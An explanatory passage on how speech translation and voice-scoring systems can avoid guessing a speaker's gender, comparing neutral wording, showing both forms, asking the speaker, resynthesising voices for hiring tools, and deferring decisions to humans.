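| Neutral wording | No wrong gender when it works; models often fail, above all in Italian and Greek | None | Needs no information about gender | Best covered |
| Both forms | Right for anyone who uses either form | A choice for each person mentioned, and a screen | Needs no information about the speaker | Not covered yet |
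| Ask only when unsure | 1.3% wrong guesses in the pitch example | A question for about 10% of speakers | Same inference as guessing | Asked more often, but need a third answer |

Conti and colleagues' best model reached 77% to 81% accuracy for women when it guessed from the voice without an override, so asking speakers their gender is not automatically more accurate. Asking does provide a correct input for people whose voice misleads a classifier, but this helps only if the model follows it.

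It is also sometimes impossible to ask the speaker, as with an old recording or a stranger whose words a tourist is translating. The 2020 researchers had to look up the speakers' biographies by hand, which works for TED talks but not for a phone call. The tourist could choose a gender for the stranger, but that would also be a guess.

To protect privacy, an app can ask "Which forms should we use for you?" and offer *nato*, *nata* and "neutral where possible" as answers. This collects only the information the grammar requires and does not ask anyone to explain their identity, whereas "Are you a man or a woman?" collects more than the app needs. The app can store the answer on the phone, apart from any recording, because the two together could reveal that someone is transgender.

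### Decisions about people

In hiring, lending and customer service, the right output does not depend on grammar, and a correct answer about gender can make things worse. Asking applicants for their gender would give a hiring tool a more accurate version of the input that discrimination law in Europe and the United States forbids it to use. An override makes no sense there either, because it would reward lying if declaring "man" raised the score and would be unnecessary if it changed nothing.

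Avoiding the choice is the approach that carries over best to other systems. The call centre can ask callers what they need, and a service that wants to know whether a caller is elderly can ask their age instead of estimating it from their voice. The hiring tool can score a transcript, since how the applicant sounds is irrelevant to most jobs. But a transcript can still reveal gender when applicants mention being mothers or playing in women's teams, and if speech recognition makes more mistakes with some voices, those mistakes would affect the score.

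A hiring tool could also do the equivalent of showing both forms, by converting every applicant's answers into a female-sounding and a male-sounding voice and averaging the two scores. Suppose the Illinois applicant whose answers scored 57, against a pass mark of 60, would score 64 in a resynthesised male-sounding voice. She would get 60.5, as would a man who gave the same answers, and the tool would not need to know either applicant's gender. This would not remove differences in articulation or intonation, and nobody seems to have tried it on a real hiring tool. A wide gap between the two scores would at least be a sign to the employer that the tool was reacting to the voice.

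Asking people their gender is still useful in audits, as long as the volunteers' answers never reach the system that scores applicants. Asking is also useful in clinics, which need to know a patient's sex and hormone treatment.

A system that declines to decide passes the case to a person. This protects an applicant only if the person does not repeat the tool's judgement, and a recruiter who listens to the recording may make the same guess from the voice. If the system declined to decide mostly on unusual voices, transgender applicants and people with voice disorders, whom classifiers already get wrong, could also wait longer for an answer than others.
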